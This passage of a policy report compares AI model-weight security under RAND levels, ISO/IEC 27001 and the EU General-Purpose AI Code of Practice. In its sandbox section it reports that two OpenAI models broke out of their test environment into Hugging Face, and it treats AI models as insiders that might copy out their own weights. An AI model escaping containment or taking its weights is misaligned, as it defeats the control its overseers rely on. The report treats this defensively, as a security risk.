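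Some of the requirements would change how a developer works. Computers with direct access to the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, within a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on bandwidth would prevent theft of the weights even if other defences failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and the task force lists as an open question whether this would rule out training one model across distant sites. It also doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

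Even this draft leaves important decisions to the developer. The developer sets the capability thresholds above which a model needs SL5 protection, and its chief security officer or site security manager approves the secure facilities. This makes the draft much closer to ISO/IEC 27001, where a risk owner inside the company accepts the residual risk, than its technical requirements suggest.

### Where developers stand now

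In 2024, RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that this hasn't changed, but it is harder to place developers on the rest of the scale. RAND's latest evidence is in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the five levels from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. This statement is tentative and doesn't rate any individual company.

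Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe steps for the third level that developers can probably begin now, which suggests that they don't assume the work is finished. They say the fourth and fifth levels might need support from the national security community. The leading developers probably have many of the basics, and some may have gone further, but nobody should assume that these developers can stop a state, even if they hold ISO certificates.

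### What enforcement would add

A stricter list of controls would not help much if companies could ignore it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that successful regimes depend on a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and companies left more gaps in their security.

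ISO/IEC 27001 has a well-developed system of verification, but its requirements are flexible and its enforcement is weak. A certification body can withdraw a company's certificate, which may lose the company some customers, but it can't fine the company or stop it from training a model.

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches for AI developers. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, informed by the case studies and by interviews.

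| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

ISO/IEC 27001 is closest to the third approach, although the industry scheme in the study would have security requirements written for AI developers. Companies join such schemes voluntarily, so strict requirements could drive them away. Under the first approach, a government agency could inspect developers, run its own penetration tests, impose penalties and suspend operations. It could also require defences against state-level attackers, regardless of how much risk the company was willing to accept. This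 would raise developers' costs and might reduce innovation. Mitch and colleagues say that the choice of approach should depend largely on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI could become.

A regulator would also need a reliable way to audit an AI company's security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, placed developing protocols for such audits seventh in its ranking of the field's most important work. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to frontier developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. Irregular therefore has a stake in the ranking, but the ranking fits the rest of the evidence. RAND has described what each level of security should look like, but there is not yet an agreed way to check whether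 a developer has reached it.

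## The EU Code of Practice: from a named standard to a goal set by the developer

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models, to give each model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It does not define "adequate", so that was left to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code").

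The Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way for developers to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies have to show compliance in some other way.

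Only a few companies need the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk.

### Three drafts and a final text

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced. The draft's security measure called for protection in proportion to a model's risks but named no standard. The drafters asked stakeholders which cybersecurity and information security standards should apply, and how these should differ from standards in other fields.

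The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, set a security goal and minimum measures. The goal, in Commitment 12, was to stop well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, in line with RAND's SL3. As a minimum, Measure 12.1 required general good practice, such as strong passwords, e-mail filtering and regular updates, in line with technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, NIST SP 800-53 and SOC 2. The drafters explained that respondents had asked for more concrete measures.

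The draft cited ISO/IEC 27001 only in Measure 12.1. Its measures on stored weights, interfaces and insiders cited other standards, mainly from NIST, and sometimes cited individual controls. ISO/IEC 27001 was a weak minimum because it leaves so much to the company, and the draft didn't ask developers to be certified.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, kept this division but made the target firmer. Developers had to meet at least SL3 or an equivalent. Those that reasonably foresaw attacks by the state hacking groups that SL4 is meant to stop had to implement SL4 protections, which the second draft had only encouraged. But most of the specific measures became illustrative examples. The drafters said they had moved to an "outcome-based approach" because stakeholders had found the security measures too prescriptive.

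The third draft gave two other ISO standards a stronger position than ISO/IEC 27001. Stakeholders had asked which existing standards they could use to demonstrate compliance with the commitment on responsibility for risk. The drafters named ISO 31000, on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management. A developer that followed the relevant parts would be presumed to have met that commitment's measures. ISO/IEC 27001 never carried such a presumption, and a developer that followed it still had to meet SL3.

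The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, doesn't name ISO/IEC 27001. It also drops NIST SP 800-53, SOC 2, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, so the drafters don't seem to have singled out ISO/IEC 27001.

| Version | Security target | Attacks by states | ISO/IEC 27001 | Outside security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | In proportion to risk | No separate rule | Not named | Accredited reviews, as one option |
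| Second draft, December 2024 | In line with SL3 | SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects them | Named for general practice | Frequent, by an accredited third party |
| Third draft, March 2025 | At least SL3 or equivalent | SL4 required if the developer reasonably foresees them | Named for general practice | Regular and independent, as an example |
| Final text, July 2025 | Attackers the developer names, above a minimum | In the goal if the developer expects them | Not named | Regular and independent, if in-house expertise is inadequate |

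The drafts included notes explaining each set of changes, but the final text has none. In their accompanying statement, the chairs mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The most likely explanation is that the drafters extended the outcome-based approach. Once a developer has to show that it can stop particular attackers, a list of standards for e-mail filters and passwords adds little. The drafters had also warned in the second draft that a fixed set of safety measures could become outdated or even counterproductive.

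### The Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1 of the final text, a developer defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its defences are intended to stop. The goal must at least cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models. It must also cover "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as operations comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These attackers have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This closely follows RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop, so the final text keeps much of the SL3 target without naming SL3.

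The goal must also cover any "other expected threat actors", which can include state-level attackers. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights must name such attackers and choose suitable defences. But the final text has no separate measures against state attackers, and the developer makes the first judgement about which attackers to expect.

The invented developer that accepted any risk scored up to 12 would have less discretion under the Code. Its Security Goal would have to cover a ten-person criminal team, whatever score it gave that risk. It could still leave out the foreign intelligence service by saying that it doesn't expect an attack from one. If its own threat reports pointed to such attacks, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, could order the developer to act.

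The developer also can't choose which computers to cover, whereas it can set the scope of an ISMS. The security commitment applies to a model throughout its life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It therefore covers research computers that hold an unreleased model's weights, although the developer may phase in protections as the model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

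A developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under ISO/IEC 27001, but the criteria apply to systemic risks, such as harm to public health or public security, rather than harm to the company. The developer must justify its criteria, add a safety margin and give the AI Office its reasoning. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed with the model until it has reduced them.

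The second and third drafts protected "associated assets", such as unreleased algorithmic insights, as well as model weights. The detailed protections in the final text are for the weights, so a developer could follow them closely and still lose the know-how behind its next model.

### Appendix 4 compared with Annex A

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and pairs each with a measure. A developer may replace a measure, but the alternative has to achieve the same objective. ISO/IEC 27001 is more permissive, because an organisation can leave out an Annex A control altogether if it justifies doing so.

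| Measure in Appendix 4 | Nearest control in Annex A | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 8.5, secure authentication | Well, though Annex A leaves the method open |
| Regular updates and patches | 8.8, technical vulnerabilities | Well |
| Policies on removable media | 7.10, storage media | Well |
| Background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights | 6.1, screening | Well, though the depth of checks is open in both |
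| Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with keys on a dedicated security chip | 8.24, use of cryptography | Partly: Annex A sets no strength |
| A registry of every device and location that stores weights | 5.9, inventory of information and assets | Partly: an inventory can be much coarser |
| Confidential computing | None specific | Beyond Annex A |
| Sandboxes to stop a model copying itself out | None specific | Beyond Annex A |

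A company with a working ISMS probably has most of the first four in place already. The registry is harder to keep accurate than an ordinary inventory. If a research team copies a half-trained model to a second cluster for an experiment, an inventory with a single entry for "model weights" could still be correct, but the Code's registry would be wrong until someone added the second cluster.

Confidential computing keeps the weights inside a protected area of the hardware while a model is running, and others can verify that this area is genuine. Disk encryption no longer protects the weights once a computer decrypts them for use. A company could adopt confidential computing under ISO/IEC 27001, but nothing in Annex A would prompt it to.

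The sandbox measure addresses the risk that a model steals its own weights. Sandboxes are isolated environments that limit what a model's code can reach. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. The models targeted another company's systems rather than OpenAI's weights, but a model that can get out of its test environment may also be able to take its weights with it.

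Some of these measures are looser than they appear in the table. The Code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", and similarly qualifies red-teaming, in which friendly attackers test the defences. It calls for outside security reviews only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a company with a strong security team could argue that it doesn't need one. By contrast, RAND's SL3 includes a break-in attempt by an elite outside team, and even ISO/IEC 27001 certification always involves an outside auditor.

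### What a certificate can add to a Model Report

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report has to set out the Security Goal, the security measures in place, and how those measures meet the goal. The developer must also justify any measure it uses in place of one listed in Appendix 4.

ISO/IEC 27001 is still relevant under the Code. Under Measure 7.3, developers are to state how far their security measures align with relevant international standards or other guidance, and the only example given is RAND's report on model weights. A recital also allows a developer to use an international standard for any part of the chapter that the standard covers. Neither passage makes a certificate compulsory or sufficient.

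A certificate is useful evidence that the company manages its security systematically and has passed regular audits. The Statement of Applicability behind it can supply much of the list of measures and show whether each is in place. This could save the developer a good deal of work for passwords, patching and staff screening.

All that evidence applies only within the certificate's scope, which may not include the computers that hold the weights. Even a certificate with the right scope doesn't show that the defences would stop ten professionals with €1 million. The results of a serious break-in test would be better evidence. The Model Report must include any available reports from the outside security reviews in Appendix 4, subject to confidentiality. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit report would be a poor substitute for those reviews, because they are supposed to check that the defences work.

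The AI Office learns much more from a Model Report than a customer learns from a certificate. The developer must submit the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For its most capable models, the developer must generally provide an update at least every six months.

The public sees much less, because developers publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details. A summary must describe the security measures in general terms, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the Security Goal. A developer could therefore publish a reassuring list of protections without disclosing whether it expects them to stop an attack by a state.

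### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the Act's duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

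The rules become enforceable a year later for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 than for newer models, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 高 explains that companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission if they think its developer has neglected cybersecurity, and that whistleblowers have a confidential channel.

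It is less certain whether the AI Office can judge a frontier developer's defences. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. To challenge a Security Goal, those staff need to know which attackers a developer should expect, but much of the evidence about state hacking is secret.

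The AI Office also depends on developers to report incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Code requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. ISO/IEC 27001 has no comparable deadline.

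A harmonised standard could eventually give developers more certainty than the Code, because following it would bring a presumption of compliance. The second and third drafts described the Code as a possible bridge to such a standard, and both left room for a European harmonised standard on cybersecurity alongside ISO/IEC 27001. EN 18286 doesn't fill this gap for model security, because it covers quality management for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 27001 is unlikely to become the harmonised standard in its present form because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets organisations choose their own controls.
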